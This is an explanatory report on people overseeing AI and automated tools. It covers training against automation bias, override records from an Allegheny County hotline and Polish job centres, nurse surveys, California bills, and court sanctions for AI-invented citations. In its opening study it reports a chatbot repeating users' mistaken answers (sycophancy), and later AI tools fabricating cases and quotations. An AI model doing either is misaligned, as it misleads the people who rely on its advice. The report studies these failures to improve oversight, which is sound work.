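Teaching people how to prompt can also improve the advice itself. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) looked at what happens when people first give a chatbot their own mistaken answer. Sixty people ranked items by how useful they would be for survival, then made a final ranking with help from an AI. The worse their first ranking, the worse the AI's advice, because the AI tended to repeat or build on what they had told it. Participants then took either general training in prompting or training focused on this tendency to agree, and did another task.

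After participants were trained, the AI repeated fewer of their mistakes, but still repeated some. The benefit came at least partly from asking better questions. A lawyer could apply the same lesson by asking what the time limit is without first saying that she thinks it is two years. The result does not show that participants got better at spotting bad advice once they had it. Since everyone took some form of training, practice on the first task may explain part of the improvement.

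### Practising on failures

Telling people that a system can fail has less effect than letting them experience a failure. The best demonstration is *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised the alarm and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure they knew about these misses.

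In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised on failures. The practised students had been checking about a third more often while the aid reported no problems. By the second unreported fault, the difference had almost disappeared (22% and 18%), presumably because the other students had learned from the first.

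Near the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it. Practice with missed alarms made no difference to this. Using the same kind of simulator, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had earlier found the reverse pattern. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to learn to doubt the function that failed and keep trusting the others. This is better than blanket distrust, but a course has to include each kind of failure that people need to catch. A nurse who has practised with missed alerts may be no better at rejecting a wrong treatment recommendation.

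Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had earlier looked at an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But checking wasn't always enough, because a fifth of those who acted on the wrong diagnosis had just looked at every reading that proved it wrong. These figures come from only 23 students. The test also took place on the same day as the training with the aid, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last.

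*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiments support this conclusion for warnings. It seems too strong for practice on failures, at least when people are learning to notice something the system has failed to report.

Too many failures in training could put people off a good tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people create diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI, which is sensible if a tool really does make errors that often. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. If half of the notes in a training session are faulty but only one in fifty is faulty at work,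 trainees may overestimate how often the tool fails. Trainers need plenty of faulty notes for practice, so they should at least tell trainees the real error rate at work.

Some employers plant errors in real work. In airport screening, software adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener whether she caught them. Police forces that use Draft One, Axon's software for writing reports from body-camera audio, can have it insert obvious mistakes that the officer must correct before filing.

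An officer who leaves in an absurd sentence has clearly not read the draft, so the method can catch people who sign without looking. It is less likely to teach officers to notice that the draft has attributed one witness's words to another. They might learn to look only for the kind of error they have already seen, as with the planted targets in visual search. Subtler planted errors would be better practice, but an officer might miss one, and the software would then have to remove it before it reached the case file.

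### Teaching people where a tool fails

Another approach is to identify the tasks a tool does badly and teach people not to use it for those. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, software sorted a model's mistakes into groups, described each group in words, and turned the descriptions into advice for users. People then did better at classifying images with an AI's help, but no better at answering exam questions with help from a language model.

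Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They use two measures of whether a group of tasks is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all of the tool's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about benefits and gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the questions are about overpayments, and it gets 30 of those wrong. The coverage is 30% and the error ratio is 1. Caseworkers who stop using the chatbot for overpayments will avoid 30 errors and lose 30 right answers, which is probably a good trade. The lesson won't help them with the 70 errors in the other 940 answers.

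Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). On a set of school maths problems, five skills met this standard for GPT-3.5-turbo, accounting for 37.6% of its errors. Only one did for GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2% of its errors. Both models are now old, and results from two models on one set of problems don't prove a trend. But if better models make fewer errors of a recognisable kind, lists of weak spots will become shorter and cover a smaller share of the errors.

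The exam questions also contained useful patterns, so a lack of patterns doesn't explain the earlier failure. The automated method was not very good at finding them, and Stringham and colleagues also blame the way the earlier study measured success. A person may rightly decide not to trust the model on a question and then get it wrong on her own. When the researchers asked people to predict whether the model would succeed or fail, teaching had a positive effect. Knowing when to doubt the chatbot is useful to a new caseworker even if she can't answer the question, because she can ask a supervisor. But a prediction test can't show whether she would stop and ask with a client waiting.

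### The studies compared

The table covers the main experiments. "Not measured" includes studies whose published results do not separate right from wrong output.

| Study | Design | Untrained control group | Change in overreliance | Change in underreliance | Follow-up after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 44 trained physicians, with or without planted errors | None | Unknown | Unknown | Not stated; one test session |
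| Qazi's group, 60 physicians | Trained physicians, with or without a language model | None | Not measured | Not measured | Not stated; one test session |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2026 | 72 trained physicians, with or without accuracy cues | None | Not measured; overall score 7.6 points higher with cues | Not measured | Not stated; one test session |
| Hayden and colleagues | Lecture, then one case before and after using AI | None | Unknown; 26 of 185 did worse after using AI | Unknown | None beyond the exercise |
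| Fan and colleagues | Role-play course, then a persuasive chatbot | Video on AI history | Not measured; 42% lower odds of being persuaded | Not measured | Same session |
| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop for some school classes | Yes | Accepted 51.5% of poor prompts, against 66.7% | Rejected 25.6% of good prompts, against 20.8%; may be chance | Two days |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 with or without an overview, on a task it did badly | GPT-4 without the overview | Probably rose; results 11 points worse with the overview | Not measured | Same experiment |
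| *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* | Tasks before and after one of two prompting courses | None | Not measured; AI repeated fewer of the user's errors | Not measured | Same experiment |
| Bahner and colleagues | Practice with missed alarms | Warning only | First unreported fault missed by 18%, against 80%; no change for wrong diagnoses | Not measured | Same day |

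## Records and surveys of overriding AI at work

Employers' records of real decisions usually don't show whether the AI's advice was right. Records from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania are a rare exception, because a software fault gave staff some wrong risk scores and researchers could later work out the correct ones.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The call worker who takes a report decides whether to "screen it in", which means a social worker will visit the family. Some reports, such as those of sexual abuse or bodily injury, must lead to an investigation. For most others, the worker has to choose, sometimes based on a vague account from the caller.

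In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that turns public records about a family into a score from 1 to 20. For each child, the model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home and the chance of another report to the hotline. Workers see the highest of these scores. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool also labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

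The fault was that the database queries feeding the model sometimes returned zero when the family's record contained something, such as earlier contact with child welfare services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which workers had a choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were far off.

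Workers often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The two rates would have been the same if workers had relied only on the displayed score. Reports that should have received the mandatory label had about the same chance of being investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

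Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, which meant investigating them. The rate was 57% for reports that should not have had the label and about 71% for those that should. If screening in counts as accepting the label, the last two rates give a d′ (the measure of how well people tell right output from wrong) of about 0.4 and a criterion of about −0.4, which is a lean towards accepting.

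That calculation is rough and probably unfair to the workers. A report that should have scored 17 but displayed an 18 had the wrong label, even though the family's estimated risk was almost the same. Workers also had to consider things the score left out, such as whether someone had investigated the family recently, so they could have good reason to screen out a report with a correct label.

The recalculated score is only a better estimate of risk, so a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right. The county's decisions after the visits are more informative. Among investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers had apparently picked out families who needed help. But this evidence covers only families that somebody visited,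 so it can't show how many children in danger the workers screened out.

The workers also paid some attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. They screened in 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%. The share of investigations that ended with no services for the family fell from 63% to 56%.

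De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for these results. The workers had heard the call, and they could still open the county's own records, which held the correct information that the fault had replaced with zeros. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. Staff hired later might not do as well, because they may never have had to judge a family's records without a score.

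The kind of fault may also have made the errors easier to notice. It erased history, so the families with the most badly underestimated scores were probably those with long records, which a worker who opened the file could hardly miss. A model that gave too little weight to some danger would leave no such discrepancy for a worker to find.

The workers also didn't discover the fault itself by correcting individual cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. But they add that workers might also have trusted the displayed facts and stopped looking at the original records.

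### Polish clerks who rarely changed the computer's category

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could get. According to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), the software took eight answers from existing records, and a clerk entered another 16 during an interview. Each answer earned up to eight points, and a secret formula turned the points into a profile.

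People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, while those in profile III had no access to the regular programmes. Special programmes were supposed to help people in profile III instead, but GISWatch's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), a report on digital government in Poland, found that 38% of local offices offered none.

Clerks had the final say but changed fewer than 4% of the profiles. Automation bias may explain some of this. In HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), Niklas, a researcher who had studied the system, describes three ways clerks used it. Many treated the computer's answer as final, others made it one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the client wanted.

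GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. This doesn't mean they thought its answers were wrong.

The rules made it easier for clerks to accept a profile than to change it, because only changes had to be justified. Clerks could change a profile only in exceptional circumstances, and the criteria behind the profiles were unclear even to them. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, groups the influences on clerks' oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had focused on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automation, an explanation that would put most of the blame on the clerk.

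Some disagreement also never reached the records, because clerks sometimes chose their questionnaire answers to get the result they wanted. A clerk who thought a client needed a training course could enter answers likely to produce profile II, and the computer would then record that she had accepted its recommendation. The figure of under 4% counts only open corrections, so it understates how often clerks resisted the tool.

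A deeper problem with judging these clerks is that nobody had established what the right profile was. The law required help appropriate to each person's needs, but the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and it later changed the target to 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that the ministry carried out no statistical analysis of people's needs or their chances of finding work. Researchers in Allegheny County could recalculate a faulty score, but recalculating a Polish profile would only have confirmed that the software had applied the formula.

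Both systems made overrides harder. Allegheny County's workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a report labelled mandatory, yet they screened out about a third of these reports. That difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why Polish clerks made so few changes. Allegheny's workers had a separate file to check and years of practice at making the decision themselves, whereas Polish clerks had typed in most of the data and did not know how the computer used it. These differences may explain the gap, but the comparison can't prove it because the two groups were also making different kinds of decisions.

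In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules because the legislation did not properly authorise collecting the data. The government abandoned the system the following year.

### What an override rate can show

An override rate can sometimes prove that people are relying on a tool badly. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong and r the share that workers override. Then, as shares of all outputs:

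wrong outputs accepted ≥ e − r

right outputs overridden ≥ r − e

Clerks changed fewer than 4% of the Polish profiles, so if 10% were unsuitable, more than 6% of people must have kept an unsuitable profile, however well the clerks chose which ones to change. Similarly, if nurses override 34% of alerts and only 10% of alerts are wrong, the correct alerts they override must make up at least 24% of all alerts.

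An override rate that matches the tool's error rate doesn't show that staff are catching the errors. If 10% of alerts are wrong and nurses override 10%, they may have caught every wrong alert or missed them all. A manager who sets a target for overrides would be rewarding nurses for meeting it without knowing whether they had caught the errors. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If overrides double in a month, the tool may have got worse, nurses may have become better at noticing its errors, or they may be too tired of alerts to read them.

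To learn more, a hospital would need to record what the nurse saw and did, then have someone else judge which alerts were right. The reviewer would need to see both accepted and overridden alerts, preferably without knowing which the nurse had accepted. A random sample of each would be enough, but it would have to be fairly large if errors were rare.

Outcomes can't always replace this review, because the worker's decision affects what happens next. If a nurse responds to an alert and her patient recovers, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. If a call worker screens out a report, no social worker visits, so there may be nothing to compare the decision with. Outcomes can also mislead when a nurse rightly overrides an alert and the patient later gets worse for another reason, because the override may then look wrong.

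### What nurses say they would do with an alert

Surveys are much easier to carry out than this kind of review. For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing AI tools that assigned patients colour-coded risk scores, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for their notes. Only 47 nurses (19.7%) had received any formal orientation or training on the tools, and the others had come across them while working.

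The nurses read eight short scenarios and rated how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the AI's recommendation. In one, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse is asked whether she would dismiss the alert and carry on with her plan. The survey measured the nurses' intention to override once. The hospital had no logs that the researchers could link to the answers, so nobody knows how many alerts these nurses really overrode, or how many of those alerts were wrong.

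Alert fatigue, the dulled response that follows too many alerts, was the strongest predictor of intention to override after the researchers adjusted for the other factors. On a scale from 8 to 40, the average override score was 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high alert fatigue. Even the high-fatigue group's answers averaged about 2.4 out of 5, on the unlikely side of the midpoint.

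Part of the link was also built into the questions, because the alert-fatigue scale asked whether nurses dismissed alerts without fully reading them, as well as how many alerts they felt they received and how relevant these were. A nurse who says she already dismisses alerts will naturally say she would dismiss another. Cause could also run the other way, since a nurse who distrusts the tool may find its alerts more tiresome.

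Still, the connection makes sense, because nurses have good reason to grow reluctant to respond when most alerts are false. Clej and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary alerts, which would address a cause of the fatigue, but they did not test in their survey whether doing so works.

The main result was that nurses fell into three groups, which the researchers labelled over-trusting (26.8%), balanced (41.0%) and resistant (32.2%). They formed the groups from six measures of the nurses' working lives and wellbeing: alert fatigue, mental workload, sleep problems, resilience, moral distress (the strain of feeling unable to do what one knows is right) and psychological safety (the belief that one can raise concerns or admit mistakes without punishment). Trust was not one of the measures. The researchers added the labels afterwards, when they saw that the most strained group had the strongest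 intention to override AI and the least strained group had the weakest. The percentages therefore don't measure how many nurses rely on AI too much, about right or too little.

The nurses labelled "over-trusting" were therefore those who were under the least strain and seldom intended to override alerts. The label would be accurate only if they accepted wrong alerts, and the survey did not measure whether they did. A well-rested nurse who expects to follow most alerts may be relying on the tool appropriately.

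More surprisingly, nurses who reported less psychological safety had a stronger intention to override, though one might expect fear of speaking up to make them override less. Clej and colleagues suggest that overriding may become automatic or covert in such a climate. A nurse can close an alert without telling anyone, but to report that the tool is unreliable, she has to talk to her manager. If this explanation is right, nurses who are afraid to speak up may dismiss many alerts but report few faults, so their managers would learn little from their experience.

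Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between alert fatigue and the intention to override. This part of the link was more than three times as large among nurses who reported low psychological safety as among those who reported high safety. This difference is a reason to test whether a better team climate would help, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that it would. All the factors together left about two thirds of the variation in nurses' intentions unexplained.

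### How much training nurses report

Other surveys give very different figures for training. *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 210 intensive care nurses in six Egyptian hospitals, and 81.4% reported some training or support in using AI tools. That is four times the Romanian figure, but the Romanian survey counted only nurses who had received formal orientation or training on at least one of the hospital's tools, while "some training or support" might include a few minutes' help from a colleague. The Egyptian study also included only nurses who said they had used AI tools, and hospitals are more likely to have trained those nurses.

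The Egyptian nurses who had received training or support did not report significantly less missed care than the others, after adjustment for experience, education and other factors. Missed care means necessary tasks that nurses left out, delayed or did not finish, so this result is weak evidence about whether training helped them recognise a wrong alert. In interviews, 14 nurses said AI tools could be useful for alerts and reviewing information, but they also worried about relying on them too much. Like the Romanian study, this one had no logs of how nurses used the tools, and the researchers didn't know which products the nurses meant.

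In its global survey, Elsevier asked clinicians a third kind of question, whether they found their AI training sufficient. People can attend a course and still find it inadequate, or have no training and feel they need none. Elsevier sells clinical AI tools, and the union NNU, which surveyed American nurses about acuity scores, has campaigned for restrictions on such tools. These interests may affect which questions the sponsors ask and which results they publicise, though they don't make the answers false.

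In the NNU survey, most of the nurses whose employers used these scores said that their own assessments differed, but they hadn't necessarily overridden the scores. If a manager uses the score to decide how many nurses a ward needs, the nurse at the bedside may have no decision to override. She can tell her manager that the patients need more care than the score implies, but the manager decides whether to act on that.

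### Whether nurses may act on their doubts

A nurse who recognises a bad AI recommendation may still hesitate to override it if she thinks she could lose her job. California Governor Gavin Newsom decided on two bills related to this by 30 September 2026. He signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent professional judgement when decision-support software informs care. He vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected workers who override that software.

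AB 1979 also bars AI from independently carrying out tasks that the law reserves for licensed professionals, according to Azra Bihorac's article *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). In *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California presents the new protections as keeping people, rather than algorithms, at the centre of health care decisions.

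AB 2575 was more specific about what would happen when a nurse disagreed with a tool. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) sets out the version of the bill that the committee proposed in April, which legislators later amended further. That version would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding the output of a decision-support system, or solely for relying on it. A worker who believed her employer had done so could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

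Protecting both choices was sensible, because if the law had protected only overrides, a nurse who was unsure about a recommendation would have had a reason to reject it even if it was right. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, said health workers were in a "double bind" because employers expected them to follow the output, but they risked blame if it was wrong and retaliation if they overrode it. Her account came from what workers had told her, so it doesn't show how common retaliation is.

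The bill also dealt with lawsuits. If a nurse follows a tool's wrong recommendation and the patient is harmed, the developer or hospital might argue that the nurse's failure to override was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that relieves them of liability. AB 2575 would have ruled out that argument, though they could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault. National Nurses United (2026), the union behind the survey of acuity scores, said the bill would prevent companies from scapegoating the health worker who had used the tool.

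A third part of the bill would have required hospitals and clinics to tell staff what a tool was for, which data it used, how it produced its output and what its known limitations were. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that nurses often don't know what goes into a tool and so can't double-check it. The disclosure requirement may have been the most useful part of the bill for helping staff judge when to rely on a tool, because a right to override doesn't help them decide when to override. For example, a nurse who knows that a deterioration score uses only the blood pressures in the record has a specific reason to doubt the score when she is two hours behind with her charting.

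Hospitals, doctors' associations and technology companies opposed the bill. A coalition that included the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association argued that it would burden long-established tools, such as basic medication alerts, and leave clinicians less time for patients. Technology groups feared it would cover scheduling and note-taking software. The April amendments partly met these objections by limiting the bill to systems whose outputs inform clinical decisions. They also removed a ban on using technology to replace or limit a worker's professional judgement. Technology groups had said the ban might discourage useful tools, such as software that screens scans for tumours.

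Even after the amendments, Sarah Rahman, a physician and chief medical information officer at an Oakland hospital, still thought in August that the bill treated low-risk and high-risk tools too much alike, though she agreed with its intent. The state public health department estimated that the bill would cost it $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year, and the Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend $3 million to $7 million.

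The hospital association's other objection, made by its spokesman David Simon, was that the bill would shield clinicians from corrective action if they overrode a tool and harmed a patient. Ortega replied that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care. The April text from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports her, since it states that the protection does not affect that duty. It also protects workers only from retaliation based "solely" on the override, so an employer could still discipline them for careless treatment of the patient.

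But an employer that wanted to punish an override could give the same reason. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert because she examined the patient and found another explanation for his fever. Her manager says he is disciplining her for an inadequate examination, not for dismissing the alert. To decide between them, somebody would have to make a clinical judgment about whether her examination was adequate.

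According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it would require the Labor Commissioner to settle questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. The objection is fair, but it concerns who should decide rather than whether nurses need protection. A future bill could send the clinical question to a nursing board or a panel of clinicians and leave the Labor Commissioner to decide whether the employer had retaliated. The veto message did not discuss the part of the bill on lawsuits, so his view of it is unknown.

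Unions did better with other bills. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the governor signed limits on how employers can use AI to dismiss and monitor workers. One of the new laws prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. It would not protect a nurse from a human manager who punishes her for overriding an alert.

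## Court cases over invented citations

Anyone can check a legal brief years later by looking up the cases it cites. When a judge finds that a lawyer cited a nonexistent case, the judge often asks how it happened and publishes the explanation. Few other workplaces leave such a clear record of professionals accepting wrong AI output. By 2026 most of these lawyers could easily have known the risk, and the records partly explain why they filed the citations anyway.

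### What the citation database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on hallucinated material. He includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated content, typically a fake citation. He makes a few exceptions for decisions where someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. Many of the cases ended in a warning with no penalty.

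The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By late November it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). On 12 October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries for lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

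The total may now be growing more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the slowdown, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Some of the fall is probably due to delays in recording and deciding cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, more than the 117 it held for the whole fourth quarter, so Charlotin was apparently still adding older decisions. Courts also take months to rule. In three of the cases below, the order came five to seven months after the brief, so the decisions of summer 2026 mostly reflect what lawyers were filing the previous winter.

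None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many of those they checked, or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about 1 in 42,000. But if lawyers and litigants used AI in only 4 million of those cases, and courts documented only one hallucination in ten, the rate would be about 1 in 420. The database also leaves out invented cases that lawyers found and deleted before filing, so it can't show how often warnings work.

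### Lawyers who had been warned

In the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion in early 2023. ChatGPT had been available for only a few months, so they could plausibly have been unaware that it invents citations. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Charlotin notes that the fine was for this later conduct as well as the original error.

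Three years later, Elrod (2026) wrote the opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. She said lawyers could certainly no longer plead ignorance of the risk of invented citations, if they ever could, given the many news stories, training presentations, articles and warnings from judges about it.

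The lawyer in *Fletcher* filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The judges listed them and asked how she had verified the brief. She said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, but the judges searched the free legal databases she named and found none of the quotations. When asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges didn't believe her, and since she described no steps to verify her claims, they concluded that she had taken none.

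She had also had a more personal warning in June 2025, when another federal court found that she had acted recklessly in a different case. She signed a sworn statement that her firm had since discussed diligence and candour, but the order doesn't establish whether those discussions covered AI. The Fifth Circuit ordered her to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

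A lawyer in Maine, representing a former student in a lawsuit over alleged abuse at a boarding school, filed citations from a generative AI program without checking them. After the school's lawyers objected, Judge Stacey Neumann looked up the sources in both the original filing and the lawyer's notice of corrections. In the order, which Folsom quotes in a newsletter, the judge found cases cited for points they did not support, quotations she could not locate, and wrong page references.

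The lawyer took responsibility, enrolled in a course on the dangers of generative AI and wrote a policy for her firm. In May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026), Neumann ordered her to attend a course on generative AI in law, submit proof of attendance, and create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat. Neumann did not fine her.

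### Large firms with policies and training

Large firms have made the same mistakes as sole practitioners and small firms, which may lack the staff to check everything. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations. Andrew Dietderich, who co-leads its restructuring group, wrote that the firm had comprehensive policies and training requirements to prevent "exactly this situation", and that the people preparing the motion had not followed the policies. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes his letter.

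Sullivan & Cromwell also had a second review, which missed the errors, according to PYMNTS. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found them. Sullivan & Cromwell then rechecked its other filings in the case and reported no further errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, Will (2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes a brief that a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger signed in January 2026 after someone had used a generative AI tool to revise it. Five days later, the other side pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer admitted that he had not verified the citations before filing and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review.

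The next day, the firm filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. The lawyer also complained that his opponents should have conferred with him before telling the court. Will replied that false citations are not open to negotiation, and that the lawyer could not delegate his duty to check citations to a paralegal, much less to an AI program. She ordered him to explain how he had used the tool and who had checked its output, and the firm to produce its AI policies and describe its training.

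Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Richards, Layton & Finger had rules on using AI, that over 200 of its staff had taken training, and that the lawyer himself led its AI subcommittee. He was therefore about the most likely person at the firm to know that AI invents citations. He had to pay $2,500, but the court did not penalise the firm.

Having several lawyers on a case doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the citations. In a patent case that ended in sanctions, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had all violated Rule 11, the federal rule on signatures, by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented legal authority. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing promises that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Each lawyer may have taken the others' signatures as a sign that the filings had been checked.

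### Errors in judges' own orders

Courts have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors, such as false quotations. Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published them that October. In New Jersey, an intern in the chambers of Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both courts issued the orders without the usual review.

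The two judges adopted different measures. Neals had banned generative AI by word of mouth, and he put the ban in writing for all clerks and interns. Wingate required a second, independent review of every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Neals's change deals with staff who don't know the rule or might later dispute it. Wingate's would help even if a clerk ignored the rule, because somebody has to find each case to print it, though a reviewer would still need to read the printouts.

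An invented citation can do more damage in a court order than in a brief. The opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes in a brief before the judge rules, but an order can take effect as soon as the court issues it.

### Not knowing and not checking

Most of these records suggest that the lawyers knew AI could invent cases, or easily could have known, and did not check. In the clearest examples, lawyers carried on after someone had told them about a specific error. In a New York appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer filed papers containing 23 fake citations, many of them after he had been alerted to the problem. He told the judges that 90% of his citations were accurate, and they fined him $5,000 for the fake ones.

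A lawyer who knows about hallucination and would never ask a chatbot for precedents may still see no danger in asking it to tighten a brief whose citations she has already checked. But in editing the brief, the chatbot can alter a quotation or change what the brief claims about a case. The *Leiske* brief went wrong after an AI revision, so a firm that checks citations should do so after the last AI edit.

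Others may wrongly assume someone else has checked. The Delaware lawyer blamed a paralegal's review, and a second review at Sullivan & Cromwell failed. People may also not notice that they are using AI. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". In a California case in January 2026, the court accepted that a non-existent citation was an honest mistake by someone relying on Bloomberg Law's research service, and Charlotin records that the court refused to impose sanctions.

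Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who teaches continuing education courses, told Bloomberg Law in *Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector* that lawyers want more guidance and "we haven't been giving them enough". He may be right that they haven't had enough guidance on what to check and when, which is harder to learn than the fact that AI makes things up.

Court records are also an imperfect guide to what people knew. The duty to check applies whether or not a lawyer understands the technology, so a judge can impose a fine without deciding whether she did. A lawyer facing punishment has reasons to claim ignorance or blame a colleague. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A court that never learned which tool a lawyer used probably learned little about what she expected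 from it.

### Real cases that do not support the point

Looking up a case's name catches an invented case, but it misses a real case cited for something that isn't in it. Elrod observes that hallucinations are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in *Fletcher* cited real decisions, so a lawyer who had checked only that they existed would have found nothing wrong. All but the first example in the table come from that brief.

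| Error | Example | Would looking up the case name reveal it? | A check that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | An airline case in *Mata* that no court had decided | Yes | Looking it up in a law report |
| Invented quotation | A sentence on sanctions that the Supreme Court never wrote | No | Searching the decision for the quoted words |
| Real case on another point | *In re Deepwater Horizon*, cited for a rule on informal notice | No | Reading the cited page |
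| Wrong outcome | A decision that upheld sanctions, cited as reversing them | No | Reading how the case ended |
| False claim about the case file | A claim that the other side never served a motion it had served | No | Checking the file |

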